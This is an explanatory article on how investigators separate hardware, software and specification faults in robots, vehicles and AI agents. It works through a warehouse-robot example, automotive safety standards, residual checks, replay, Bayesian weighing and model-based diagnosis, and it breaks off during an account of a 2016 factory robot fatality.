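# How investigators tell hardware, software and specification faults apart in autonomous systems, from robots to AI agents

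## What makes a fault one of hardware, software or specification?

Fault diagnosis in autonomous systems means finding out why a machine that acts without step-by-step human control did something nobody intended. The machine may be a warehouse robot, a drone, a driverless car or an AI agent (a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using software tools). Investigators usually want to know whether the fault is one of hardware, software or specification. In a hardware fault, a physical part has broken. In a software fault, the program does not do what its requirements call for. In a specification fault, the parts and the program worked as planned, but the plan was wrong. The repair depends on the type of fault, since a new sensor won't fix a bad requirement. Operators also need to know the type to judge how many other machines may be affected.

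Engineers commonly describe an autonomous system as a loop of sensing, deciding and acting. Sensors take readings of the surroundings, software uses them to estimate what is where and choose the next move, and motors, brakes or grippers carry it out. The move then changes what the sensors detect next. An AI agent receives text from files and tools instead of sensor readings, and issues commands instead of moving motors. Because each stage depends on the one before it, an error at one stage can cause a failure at a later one, as when a faulty camera lens leads a vehicle to crash.

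### Fault, error and failure

The terms for following a mistake along that path come from dependable computing, the branch of engineering concerned with systems that people have to rely on. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines three terms that people mix up in ordinary speech. A failure is an event in which the behaviour that users receive from a system departs from correct behaviour. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

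A robot that carries bins between steel racks might have a loose connector behind its left distance sensor. The connector causes no trouble for weeks. Then the robot rolls over a joint in the floor, the contact breaks for an instant, and the robot stores a distance of 20 centimetres on its left, where the aisle is clear. The steering software plans a path away from the nonexistent obstacle, and the robot swerves into the right-hand rack. The loose connector is the fault, the false distance in memory is the error, and the swerve is the failure.

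The fault was dormant until the bump activated it. Many errors in memory never affect the machine's behavior. A fresh reading may overwrite the false distance before the steering software uses it, or a second sensor may supply a correct value. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) gives a driving example. If a car's object detector misses an obstacle in a single frame, the car may briefly stop braking and then compensate by braking harder, but repeated misses during the approach end in a collision. An investigator who finds one wrong value in a log therefore still has to show how it led to the crash.

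A fault can also be far from the failure it causes. In *Using Dynamic Binary Instrumentation to Detect Failures in Robotics Software*, Katz, Timperley and Le Goues (2022) describe a fault they planted in ArduCopter, an open-source drone autopilot. The code for the command that changes altitude wrote past the end of its allotted memory. This had no visible effect until the drone ran the command for setting down a payload, whose code read the corrupted location. An investigator who examined only the payload command would have missed the fault.

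The chain also repeats at every level of a machine, since the failure of a component is a fault in the system that contains it. The sensor's supplier would call the false reading the failure and a worn spring in the connector the fault, while the team that wrote the steering software would call the same reading an external fault. Both descriptions are right, so investigators need to state which system they mean when they name a fault.

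### What each kind of fault departs from

A hardware fault occurs when a part departs from its physical design, like the loose connector, or when something physical disturbs it. Avizienis and colleagues count radiation and power surges as hardware faults. They also count heating a memory chip with a hairdryer to corrupt its contents, even though the chip is not broken and the heating is deliberate.

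A software fault is a departure from the requirements. Suppose the connector is tight and the robot's sensors correctly detect a box jutting out of the right-hand rack. The requirements call for the robot to steer left, away from the box, but a programmer has put a minus sign in the wrong place, so the robot steers right and ends up in the same rack as before.

In a specification fault, the specification departs from what people needed. Suppose a warehouse robot's sensor reads correctly and its code meets every requirement. One requirement, written for three-metre aisles, is that the robot turn sharply away from anything that comes within half a metre. The warehouse has since added more racks, which narrowed the aisles. When a worker reaches out an arm, the robot turns as specified and hits a rack. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) mentions a United States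 recall of a driving automation system whose makers had programmed it to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour, against traffic law.

Specification faults are harder to establish than hardware or software faults because the system's behaviour may not contradict any document. The flaw can be an omission, an unwarranted assumption or even a typing mistake, and people may recognise a failure only from its consequences. Avizienis and colleagues accept that failures can therefore be "subjective and disputable".

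Hardware, software and specification faults also differ in how many machines they affect. A worn part normally affects one machine, while a coding mistake is in every copy of the program. A backup computer of identical design therefore protects against physical breakdown, but not against a design fault that the same input activates every time. To protect against such design faults, Avizienis and colleagues prescribe separate designs that perform the same function. Separate designs still don't protect against a wrong requirement if both design teams work from it.

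A microprocessor can match its design exactly and still compute wrongly because the design contains a mistake. Manufacturers keep finding such mistakes throughout a processor's life and publish them as "errata". The chip is hardware, but every copy has the flaw, as with software. Safety engineers therefore also distinguish random failures, which come from wear and chance damage, from systematic failures, which come from mistakes in design or development.

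### Two standards for road vehicles

Carmakers have to turn these ideas into procedures, and two international standards cover different parts of the problem. One of them, ISO 26262, deals with random and systematic malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. Its vocabulary, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can make a component or a whole system fail. It defines an error as a discrepancy between a computed or measured value and the correct one, and a failure as the end of an intended behaviour because of a fault.

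Koopman and Widen point out that the standard measures malfunction against what the designers "intended", so it implicitly treats a vehicle that carries out its design perfectly as safe. The 2011 edition included a note that incorrect specification is a source of failure, but the 2018 edition omits it.

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise even when a system is free of the faults addressed in ISO 26262. It calls their causes "functional insufficiencies" and divides them into two kinds. An insufficiency of specification is a wrong or incomplete requirement. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit that contributes to dangerous behaviour. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) illustrates the first with a car that follows too closely because its following distance was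 never fully specified, and the second with a working front radar that has limited range.

An insufficiency of specification is the same thing as a specification fault. Performance insufficiencies are harder to assign to one of the three kinds. If a radar has the range stated in its data sheet, it has no hardware fault, and the mistake was choosing it for roads that need a longer range. Czarnecki and Kuwajima likewise class a detection range badly chosen for the intended roads as an insufficiency of specification. But they class an object detector that misses too many obstacles as a performance insufficiency, and the kind of fault then depends on whether anyone had written down a limit on misses.

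The line between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 is partly a matter of convenience. The introduction to ISO 21448 acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be read as systematic faults, but keeps the two separate because they call for different measures. Because of this separation, engineers must keep two sets of documents consistent, according to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), which also does not find a way to validate an ISO 26262 safety concept when sensors are noisy. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) identifies a circularity in ISO 21448, which explains hazardous behaviour in terms of functional insufficiencies and defines functional insufficiencies in terms of hazardous behaviour.

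Both standards exist mainly to help designers prevent accidents, and people who classify accidents afterwards have not always followed the standards' division between faults and insufficiencies. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) criticises an earlier classification of crashes and disengagements (moments when the automation hands over or a human takes over) for not clearly separating the two. The standards' wording may still change. Work on a new ISO 21448 began in October 2025, according to *Road vehicles*, an entry in the project register of the German standards institute, DIN, which also lists a part of the next ISO 26262 as a draft.

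### Where the borders blur

A sensor can work within its limits and still be useless in the conditions around it, as a camera can be in fog. In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) include weather and dirt in their catalogue of camera, lidar and radar faults, but note that these are not sensor faults in the strict ISO sense. Some entries are harder to classify. A small crack in a lens lets in moisture, which condenses and scatters light in ways that neither the crack nor the damp air would alone. They also write that miscalibration through ageing may or may not count as a fault in the ISO sense, depending on the safety analysis.

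Robotics developers run into the same difficulty. In a 2015 survey, reported in *Results of the Survey Failures in Robotics and Intelligent Systems*, Wienke and Wrede (2017) left the environment off their list of causes because it is not a component defect. When asked for further causes, respondents added it eight times, more often than any other. Investigators can settle such a case by checking the record of the conditions the robot was intended for. If the warehouse robot's requirements included operation in dust and the chosen sensor cannot handle it, the design doesn't meet the requirements. If nobody considered dust, the requirements are at fault. If the manual excluded dusty conditions, the investigator has to find out why the robot was used in them.

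A missing check is a software fault if the requirements called for it and a specification fault if they did not. In the case of the loose connector, the left-hand distance dropped from two metres to 20 centimetres in a hundredth of a second, a change no rack or person could cause. A plausibility check, a few lines of code that reject physically impossible readings, would have caught it. The loose connector is itself a hardware fault, so the collision has at least two faults behind it. Avizienis and colleagues consider such combinations common, and call an internal fault that lets an external one cause harm a "vulnerability". They also observe that the less a component guards against another's failures, the more its designers have trusted that other component, perhaps without thinking about it.

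Machine learning is the hardest case for this scheme, because developers train a learned component on examples instead of writing a requirement for each input. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) asks what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) treats training data as an implicit but imprecise specification. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) argues that a training set cannot replace a specification, because a specification covers an unlimited range of inputs, while a training set is finite, may include too few dangerous situations, and can become outdated as the world changes.

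Engineers can still write some requirements. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* gives "identify pedestrians" as one that they can trace to a hazard, and adds that they can specify the training data carefully and check it. But how a fault is classified can then depend on which requirement is applied. Suppose a detector misses a man carrying a large sheet of cardboard. Under "identify pedestrians", the miss is a software fault. If the data requirements never mentioned people with large objects, it looks like a specification fault. And if the developers promised to detect 99 pedestrians in 100, a single miss may break no requirement. Because such limits are hard to define, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) recommends monitoring the component while it runs.

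Errors are harder to define in the part of the loop that makes decisions. Engineers can compare an object detector's output with what was on the road. Czarnecki and Kuwajima note that a planned manoeuvre has no such ground truth, so engineers can only judge its quality or check it against an agreed policy.

### Trigger, defect and blame

The joint in the warehouse floor triggered the swerve, but the underlying defect was the loose connector, which would still be loose at the next bump if the joint were filled. The similar term in ISO 21448 is "triggering condition", the feature of a scenario that starts the dangerous reaction. Triggers tend to attract attention because they come last and are easy to see. Koopman and Widen describe a crowd of robotaxis that stopped in the street, reportedly because a nearby concert had overloaded the mobile phone network. The concert was the trigger, and the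 defect was a dependence on the network that left the cars stranded without it. Koopman and Widen ask what would happen if an earthquake cut communications instead.

Avizienis and colleagues call a fault "elusive" when nobody can reliably trigger it again. They judge that most faults left in large, complex software are elusive, because only a rare combination of internal state and outside requests triggers them. A code defect may therefore still have caused a failure that does not recur when investigators replay the recorded inputs.

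Naming the kind of fault does not settle who is to blame. A loose connector is a hardware fault whether it worked loose through ordinary vibration, because a fitter was in a hurry, or because a manager cancelled the inspections. Avizienis and colleagues describe faults that developers introduce knowingly but without malice, usually to improve performance or reduce cost, and that nobody recognises as faults until something has failed. They say a board of inquiry or a court should decide whether such a decision was malpractice. The technical finding also involves judgement, as the word "adjudged" in their definition of a fault indicates. Investigators have to decide whether to trace the collision back only to the connector, or further, to the factory that fitted it or the office that set the inspection budget.

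## How do investigators separate one kind of fault from another?

A warehouse robot might swerve into a rack because a connector is loose, a programmer misplaced a minus sign, or the requirements assume wider aisles than the warehouse now has. These faults look the same on video, so investigators need records from inside the machine. They preserve the evidence, put the records on one timeline, list the explanations that could account for them, and choose tests whose results would differ depending on which explanation is correct.

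### Evidence and clocks

The records can disappear quickly. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*, note that recorders have limited storage and write new data over old. An aircraft's flight data recorder typically holds the last 17 to 25 hours, but a car's may hold only 30 seconds. A robot that stays switched on after a collision can therefore erase the record of it.

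Physical evidence is just as easy to lose. If a technician unplugs the distance sensor to inspect it and plugs it back in, the loose connector may make good contact again, and later tests will find nothing. Shipping can also damage parts. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) reports that 7% of the suspect processor chips Google returned from its data centres to their manufacturers for analysis were damaged on the way. It is safer to photograph the machine, copy its logs and note its software version and settings before anyone touches it.

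The robot, the warehouse cameras and the wireless network have separate clocks. If the camera footage shows the robot hitting the rack at 14:03:20 and the robot's log records the same impact at 14:03:17, the robot's clock is three seconds behind the camera's, so investigators add three seconds to every entry in the log. This correction can change the order of events. If the network dropped out at 14:03:18 by the camera's clock, the uncorrected log would put the collision before the dropout, when it actually came two seconds after. Investigators can check whether the gap between the clocks was constant by comparing the times recorded for a second event, such as the robot leaving its charging station.

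### Recorders for robots

Aircraft have carried flight recorders since 1958. In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed an equivalent for robots, which they named the "ethical black box" because they consider it unethical to deploy a robot without one. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) develops the idea into a draft standard for robots that interact directly with people. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect the robot's behaviour. Each record of the robot's operation includes the time from both the recorder and the robot, in case their clocks differ.

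The draft has separate fields for what the software told a motor to do and what the motor did. In the warehouse case, a commanded wheel angle of zero and a measured angle of 30 degrees would point to the steering motor, its wiring or the sensor that measures the angle. If the command was itself 30 degrees, the trouble began earlier in the loop, and investigators would next check the distance reading the steering software had received. The draft also has a field for the robot's decision and the reason for it.

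However, all the sensor, motor and decision fields in the draft are optional, so a recorder could comply and still store little useful data. The control software itself generates the "reason", so the reason may be wrong if the software is faulty. A recorder that stores only ten readings a second will also usually miss a contact that breaks for a hundredth of a second.

Researchers on Winfield and Jirotka's project have rehearsed investigations by staging accidents. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (2024), Winfield, Webb and colleagues had volunteers act out an accident with a wearable robotic frame. Other volunteers then interviewed the wearer and the witnesses and considered their testimony alongside the black box data.

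### Listing explanations that disagree

Once investigators have a timeline, they can ask which events mattered. One technique is why-because analysis, in which they list the facts and apply a counterfactual test to pairs of them, asking whether one would have happened if the other had not. They don't test every pair, because common sense reduces the work to between two and ten tests per fact, according to *An Example of Why-Because Analysis*. A list of 20 facts therefore takes 40 to 200 tests, rather than the 380 needed to test every ordered pair.

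Winfield and colleagues (2020) work through a fictional case in which an elderly woman, Rose, falls in her kitchen and her care robot does not raise the alarm. She had forgotten to put on her alarm bracelet, but the alarm would have failed even if she had worn it, because the bracelet's signal had to reach the robot through a wireless hub in the home, and the robot had been losing its connection to the hub. The fictional investigators also conclude that disinfectant had "almost certainly" damaged the robot's sensors. They base this on a cleaner's account of her routine and erroneous data in the log, but do not test it. They could have examined the sensors, or compared the robot with others of the same model that had not been disinfected.

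A test is useful only if the rival explanations predict different results. In *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, Thierauf and Scheutz review 445 deployments of Sentry, an underwater survey robot, and give the example of a sensor that keeps failing partway through a dive. Water pressure could be flooding it, or someone could have configured it to switch off after a set time. A long dive in shallow water would distinguish the two, because a sensor that leaks only at depth should keep working and one on a timer should stop. Another ordinary dive would not, because the sensor would fail either way. Thierauf and Scheutz add that establishing causes generally requires access to the running system, and that written dive reports are rarely enough.

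### Bench tests and swaps

The most direct test of a part is to remove it and try it on a workbench. If the distance sensor gives false readings there too, it is probably defective. If it works normally, the result is harder to interpret. In the warehouse robot the fault is in the connector, which may stay behind when the sensor goes to the workshop. The bench may also lack the vibration, heat or load that triggers the fault. An equipment specialist quoted in Aviation Today's *Avoiding NFF* (2005) described ageing autopilot units that failed in flight but were "perfect in the test environment". Harsher tests may expose such faults, but Mitra and colleagues warn that aggressive test conditions can make fault-free chips fail.

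Finding a defect doesn't show that it caused the accident either. The impact with the rack could have loosened the connector. Australia's transport accident investigators therefore ask both whether a factor existed and whether it had an influence, as ATSB's *Investigation report terminology* explains. The warehouse robot's log can help answer both questions if it contains similar false readings from before the collision.

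A swap test checks a suspect part under working conditions. For example, technicians move a suspect sensor to a healthy robot and put a healthy sensor in the original robot. If the false readings move with the sensor, the sensor is at fault. If they stay with the original robot, the cause is something that was not moved, such as the wiring, the mounting or the software. Technicians should swap one part at a time, because swapping several at once may fix the robot without showing which part was bad.

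When a sensor is swapped between two robots, the symptom may also disappear from both, because reconnecting the sensor can fix a poor electrical contact. A rare fault can also take a long time to reappear. Suppose false readings occur at random, on average once every 50 hours. If the fault is still present, the chance of seeing no false readings in 50 hours is about 37%, and it takes about 150 hours to bring that chance down to 5%. An afternoon without a false reading is therefore almost no evidence that the fault is gone.

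### Comparing sensors by residuals

A second sensor that measures the same thing offers a check without taking the robot apart. Engineers calculate a residual, the difference between the measured value and the value they expected:

r = y − ŷ

Here y is the sensor's reading and ŷ is the prediction, which may come from a second sensor or from a mathematical model. *Fault-tolerant Control of Robot Manipulators with Sensory Faults using Unbiased Active Inference* (2021) defines the residuals for a robot arm in this way. The diagnostic software reports a fault when the size of the residual exceeds a threshold T:

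|r| > T

In the warehouse, the left sensor reads 20 centimetres and a second sensor facing the same way reads 198, so the residual is −178 centimetres. Its magnitude is far above the 10-centimetre threshold, so the sensors clearly disagree.

The threshold must be above zero because noise and imperfect models produce small residuals even in healthy machines. *A Geometric Approach to Fault Detection and Isolation of Two-Dimensional (2D) Systems* (2015) simulates many fault-free runs and sets the threshold from their largest residuals. *Sensor Fault Detection and Isolation via Networked Estimation* (2020) derives a series of thresholds that healthy residuals stay below with probabilities of more than 68%, 95% and 99%. Even the 99% threshold can be too low. If one healthy reading in 100 exceeds it, a sensor that takes 100 readings a second gives about one false alarm every second. But a higher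 threshold hides small faults and slow drift. *Design of a Health Monitoring System for a Planetary Exploration Rover* (2024) therefore varies the threshold. It monitors residuals in the rover's heading and speed, and reduces false alarms by raising the threshold when the input changes rapidly.

*Fault detection and diagnosis* (2019), which shares its name with a branch of control engineering, distinguishes detecting a fault from isolating it, which means working out where it is. If two sensors disagree, engineers can detect a fault but not isolate it, since either sensor could be wrong. With three identical sensors, they can suspect the one that disagrees with the other two. Extra sensors add weight and cost, so engineers often calculate the third value instead, a method that *Design and Selection of Additional Residuals to Enhance Fault Isolation* (2020) calls analytical redundancy. For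 the warehouse robot, they can use its speed and previous reading, which predict about two metres of clear space on its left. Only the second sensor's reading fits that prediction, so the left sensor is the suspect.

Agreement between two sensors is weaker evidence than disagreement, because sensors that share a dusty cover or a power supply can be wrong together. If both correctly measure a worker's arm as 40 centimetres away, investigators can rule out a sensor fault, but they still do not know whether the robot should have turned so sharply.

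### Replaying the recorded inputs

In a replay, engineers feed the recorded inputs back into the robot's software, usually on another computer, to see whether the swerve recurs. A recurrence does not prove a software fault, because bad sensor data in the recording can also cause it. In the case of the loose connector, the recording contains the false distance of 20 centimetres, and sound software will turn away from it just as it did in the aisle. The swerve in the narrow aisle will also recur, because the software applies the same requirement to the same arm.

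A replay in which the robot drives straight on is more informative. It suggests that the fault may lie in something the replay left out, such as the steering motor, the robot's own processor or the exact timing of events. The cause could still be one of the elusive coding mistakes described earlier. Repeating the run on the original processor does not settle the matter either. Mitra and colleagues found that a defective chip may not make an error every time it runs the same program, because its voltage, temperature and internal state vary.

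Replay is more useful when engineers change one thing at a time. They might replace the false 20 centimetres with two metres and run the software again. If the robot now goes straight, the false reading caused the swerve. This counterfactual test shows which input changed the robot's behaviour, but not whether that input was accurate. Deleting the worker's arm from the recording would also prevent the swerve in the narrow aisle, even though the arm was really there. To find out whether an obstacle existed, investigators still need the second sensor's data or the camera footage.

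The changed replay also soon runs out of valid data, because once the simulated robot takes a different path, the recorded readings come from places it no longer visits. Engineers then need a simulator to generate new readings, and errors in the simulator can mislead them. AI agents are also hard to replay because a language model can respond differently to the same input, so investigators have to restart it many times from the same point.

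### Comparing code with requirements, and one robot with the fleet

Investigators separate software faults from specification faults by checking the code against the requirements, because replay cannot tell the two apart. Reviewers take each requirement, find the code that implements it and test that code on inputs with known answers. The code with the misplaced minus sign fails because it turns the robot towards the box. The code for the narrow aisle passes because it turns the robot sharply at half a metre, as required.

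Passing is good evidence that the code is correct only if the review covered the right part of the program. In the drone autopilot described earlier, the right part was not the command that failed. The comparison also assumes that the requirement is right, so investigators cannot use it to show that half a metre is a sensible distance. If nobody wrote a requirement down, they cannot make the comparison at all.

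A company with many robots can also check whether the others behave the same way. If 40 robots with the same software pass the same spot without trouble, a worn part in the one that crashed becomes a more likely cause. If they all swerve, the most likely cause is the code or the requirements. Google uses its server fleet in a related way, monitoring it for signs of defective machines. Mitra and colleagues report that, for one type of server, Google found 49% of the defective machines through known warning signs and suspicious events in its health-monitoring system, and 12% through tests before the machines entered service.

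The comparison misleads investigators when the robots differ in more than their condition. If only one robot works in the narrow aisle, only that one will swerve, and a specification fault will look like a worn part. Investigators can avoid this error by sending a second robot down the same aisle past the same obstacle. A bad batch of connectors can look like a coding mistake, because many robots fail together. Investigators can avoid that error by checking which robots got their connectors from that batch.

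### Weighing the results

No single test settles the question, so investigators have to combine several imperfect ones. Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory, shows how. They start with a probability for each explanation, multiply it by the chance of the observed result if that explanation is true, and rescale the products so that they add up to one. For an explanation H and a test result E:

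P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

P(E) is the sum of the products for all the explanations.

Suppose a robot has swerved into a rack, and investigators find that replay reproduces the swerve, the redundant sensors agree, and the code meets its requirements. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Hardware | Software | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
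| Chance that replay reproduces the swerve | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Chance that redundant sensors agree | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance that code meets its requirements | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Product of the four numbers | 0.0324 | 0.0284 | 0.2031 |
| Final probability | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The replay barely changes the probabilities, because all three explanations predicted the same result. They are now 0.39 for hardware, 0.35 for software and 0.26 for specification. The agreement between the sensors cuts hardware to 0.07, which leaves software most likely at 0.53 and specification at 0.40. The code review then lowers software to 0.11 and raises specification to 0.77. Hardware also rises slightly, to 0.12, because software has become less likely.

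The answer depends on the starting probabilities. If investigators had given a specification fault a probability of only 0.10, and kept the ratio between hardware and software, the same results would raise it to 0.53. The answer depends as much on whether the sensors can fail together. If both sat behind one dusty cover, the chance that they would agree despite a hardware fault might be 0.5 instead of 0.1. With the original starting probabilities, a specification fault would then come out at 0.52 and a hardware fault at 0.41, too close to justify rewriting the requirements without checking the cover. The calculation also assumes that the tests do not tend to go wrong together and that there is only one fault, though real accidents often involve more than one.

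Few investigators have figures good enough for such a calculation. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau acknowledges that investigators can rarely use mathematical probability, so they choose words by judgement instead. It gives those words approximate numerical meanings, with "likely" or "probable" meaning more than 66%. The specification fault would be "likely" at 0.77 but not at 0.52. If there is too little evidence for an estimate, the bureau wants investigators to say so in the report rather than call the explanation "unlikely".

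### Model-based diagnosis

Investigators need a list of possible explanations before they can apply Bayes' rule. Two papers showed how a computer could produce that list from a description of how a machine should work. *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) set out the logic, and *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) described a program that found faults in digital circuits. The method needs only the system description, a list of components, and observations of what the machine did, so it works without a catalogue of the ways parts break.

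For example, a robot might have three components: a distance sensor, steering software and a warning lamp. The sensor sends its reading to both the software and the lamp. The software is designed to turn the robot, and the lamp to light up, only when the reading is below half a metre. The aisle ahead is clear for two metres, but the robot turns and the lamp lights up.

If the sensor and the steering software were both working, the robot would have gone straight. It did not, so at least one of them must be faulty. The two form what Reiter calls a conflict set, a group of components that cannot all be working, given the observations. The sensor and the lamp form another conflict set, because the lamp would be off if both were working.

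- {sensor, steering software}
- {sensor, lamp}

A diagnosis must include at least one component from every conflict set. Reiter also requires it to be minimal, meaning that it stops working as an explanation if any component is taken out. He proved that the sets with these two properties are exactly the possible diagnoses. There are two here:

- {sensor}
- {steering software, lamp}

A broken sensor would explain everything, and so would broken steering software combined with a broken lamp. The set {sensor, steering software} also contains a component from each conflict set, but it is not minimal, because the sensor alone is enough.

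De Kleer and Williams then use probabilities to choose the next measurement. If each component independently has a 1 in 100 chance of failing, a single sensor fault starts out about 100 times as likely as a double fault in the software and the lamp. The best measurement is the one expected to leave the least uncertainty, which here is the sensor's output. A reading of 20 centimetres would mean that the sensor is faulty, and a reading of two metres would mean that the software and the lamp both are. The approach matters more in larger machines. Their example circuit has five components, which allows 32 combinations of working and broken parts. Two output readings reduce these to four minimal diagnoses and the larger sets of faults that contain them.

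The same logic applies to programs. *Modeling State in Software Debugging of VHDL-RTL Designs* treats the code's statements and expressions as the components and a test case as the observation. Automated fault-finding tools still build on this approach, including the one in *Model-Based Diagnosis with Multiple Observations* (2025), which covers both circuits and C programs.

The method cannot find a fault in the description it starts from. De Kleer and Williams write that in troubleshooting "the model is presumed to be correct", so the method attributes every mismatch between the description and the system's behaviour to a faulty part. In the narrow aisle there was no mismatch, because the robot turned sharply when an arm came within half a metre, as the description requires. Reiter proved that in such a case the only diagnosis is the empty set, meaning that no part is faulty.

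Investigators can avoid this problem by adding a description of what people needed, such as "the robot must not hit a rack", and listing the turning rule as a component that could be wrong. De Kleer and Williams define components broadly enough to allow this. The collision then conflicts with the assumption that the sensor, the software and the rule are all sound, so the rule becomes a possible cause, but only if someone thought to list it.

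### Intermittent faults and "no fault found"

Model-based diagnosis also has trouble with intermittent faults, such as a connector that fails only over bumps. De Kleer and Williams assume that a value stays the same once measured, which rules such faults out. In *Efficient Model Based Diagnosis*, Roos (1993) writes that engineers diagnosing machines that change over time can either allow for intermittent faults or assume there are none and get a more precise diagnosis.

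Intermittent faults are common, and they can have causes other than a loose wire. Most of the failures that Thierauf and Scheutz studied in the underwater robot were intermittent. They included software processes that crashed and restarted, and gaps in navigation when sensors were out of range. *Automated System-Level Software Testing of Industrial Networked Embedded Systems* (2021) draws on more than half a million results from nine months of nightly testing. It lists nine factors behind intermittent failures, among them network problems, random numbers and faults in the test system itself.

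Intermittent failures are harder to explain than consistent ones. In *Intermittently Failing Tests in the Embedded Systems Domain* (2020), engineers found a cause for every test that failed consistently, but not for several that failed intermittently. They used an average of 2.9 diagnostic tools when they found a hardware or software fault, and 4.5 when they could not explain the failure.

When a workshop cannot reproduce a reported problem, it commonly labels the part "no fault found". Khan, Phillips and colleagues (2014), in *No Fault Found Events in Maintenance Engineering Part 1*, put the usual rate for aircraft electronics at 30% to 50%. In their example, a fleet sends back 100 units a year at £10,000 each, so if half have no detectable fault, the airline spends £500,000 a year on those. NCMS's *Taking Aim at Hard-to-Hit, Intermittent Wiring Faults with Improved Test Equipment* estimates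 that no-fault-found events cost the US Department of Defense about $2 billion a year, with intermittent faults as the main cause.

The label "no fault found" covers different situations. The part may have an intermittent fault, or the workshop's test may be inadequate. Often the part is healthy and a technician removed the wrong one. Khan and colleagues describe mechanics who are under pressure to return an aircraft to service and replace three units at once because that is quicker than finding the bad one. The aircraft works again, and the workshop finds nothing wrong with the two healthy units. Some British aerospace engineers would prefer "fault not found", because "no fault found" suggests that there was probably no fault.

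Faults in computer chips can also be hard to reproduce. Mitra and colleagues report that manufacturers could not reproduce the problem in 36% of the suspect chips Google sent back, even though Google had chosen cases that looked worth analysing. Manufacturers often cannot run Google's full programs in their own labs. Some of the chips may have had a design mistake instead of a manufacturing defect, and others were probably healthy, because Google sometimes sent a whole group when it could not tell which chip was bad. Defects can also take a long time to show. In tests of processors already known to be defective, the median rate was about one wrong output per 1,200 hours of checking. At that rate, a test lasting a few hours would usually find nothing.

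The more reliably a test catches a fault, the more a clean result should reassure investigators. If they give a hardware fault a probability of 0.40 and the bench test catches such faults only half the time, a clean result lowers the probability to 0.25. A test that catches 95% of them would lower it to 0.03. The part's history helps too. Khan and colleagues list poor use of maintenance records among the reasons for repeated removals, and mention "rogue units" that keep coming back. A sensor that has gone to the workshop three times from three different robots is more likely to be faulty than its clean test results suggest. If one robot has gone through three healthy sensors, the fault is probably in its wiring.

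## Which faults do records of robots and industrial machines show most often?

Investigators who use Bayes' rule need a starting probability for each kind of fault, which they can estimate from past cases, but published records disagree about which kind is most common. Specification faults are the most common in a British count of control-system failures, software faults are the most common in collections of robot bugs, and robotics developers who answered a survey ranked hardware faults first. Much of the disagreement comes from who kept each record and what they left out.

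### Control systems in British industry

*Out of control* (2003), published by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), analysed 34 incidents involving control systems, the equipment that reads a machine's sensors and operates its motors, valves and alarms. It described 12 incidents in detail, summarised the other 22, and sorted all 34 by the stage of the system's life in which the primary cause arose. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the percentages, from which the numbers of incidents can be calculated.

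| Stage of the primary cause | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

Commissioning is the testing and adjustment engineers do before a new system enters service. Specification and design together account for 59% of the primary causes, so most of the causes were in place before anyone installed the equipment.

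O'Reilly's *Chapter 33. Control*, from the book *What Went Wrong?*, gives an example of an inadequate specification. A plant used its water supply for firefighting and had an alarm that sounded if the pressure fell, so that staff could switch to another supply. Someone shut off the water by mistake, but pressure trapped in the pipe kept the alarm silent. The alarm could detect low pressure, as its specification required, but its designers had wanted to know whether water was available.

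The 44% is a rough figure. Even if HSE had drawn the 34 incidents at random from all such failures, 15 out of 34 would be compatible with a true share between about 29% and 61%. HSE wrote the booklet to raise awareness, using cases in which people could have prevented obvious defects, and did not present them as a random sample. The analysis dates from the first edition, in 1995, although HSE still considered its findings valid in 2003.

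The stages also do not match the three kinds of fault. A failure that began in operation and maintenance might involve a worn part or a skipped inspection, and a change after commissioning might be a new sensor or a new program, so the table gives no share for hardware faults. Even the specification group can be read in different ways. IPESearch's *Endress Hauser safety system design* describes it as specifying the wrong equipment for the application, but the classification it reproduces is broader, covering what a safety function must do and how dependable it must be.

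Choosing one primary cause per incident hides the others. According to SOE, HSE inspector Steve Shaw told an engineering conference that a study of around 100 serious incidents had found more than one cause in every case. HSE also sponsored a project to create a fuller scheme, *Learning from incidents involving E/E/PE systems* (electrical, electronic or programmable electronic systems). The project began by reviewing existing techniques for analysing causes.

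### A stopped robot that restarted

A single fault label can leave out much of what happened in an accident, as a death at a car-parts factory in Alabama shows. On 18 June 2016, an assembly line stopped at Ajin USA, a supplier to Hyundai and Kia. Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old machine operator, and three co-workers entered a robot cell, an enclosure containing several robots and other machines, to clear a sensor fault. A robot inside the cell then restarted abruptly and crushed Elsea, according to *Administrative law judge affirms citations; Alabama automotive parts supplier to pay $1.3M* (2023) from OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator. She died the next day, according to Business Insurance's *Auto parts maker must pay more than $1M in worker's death* (2023).

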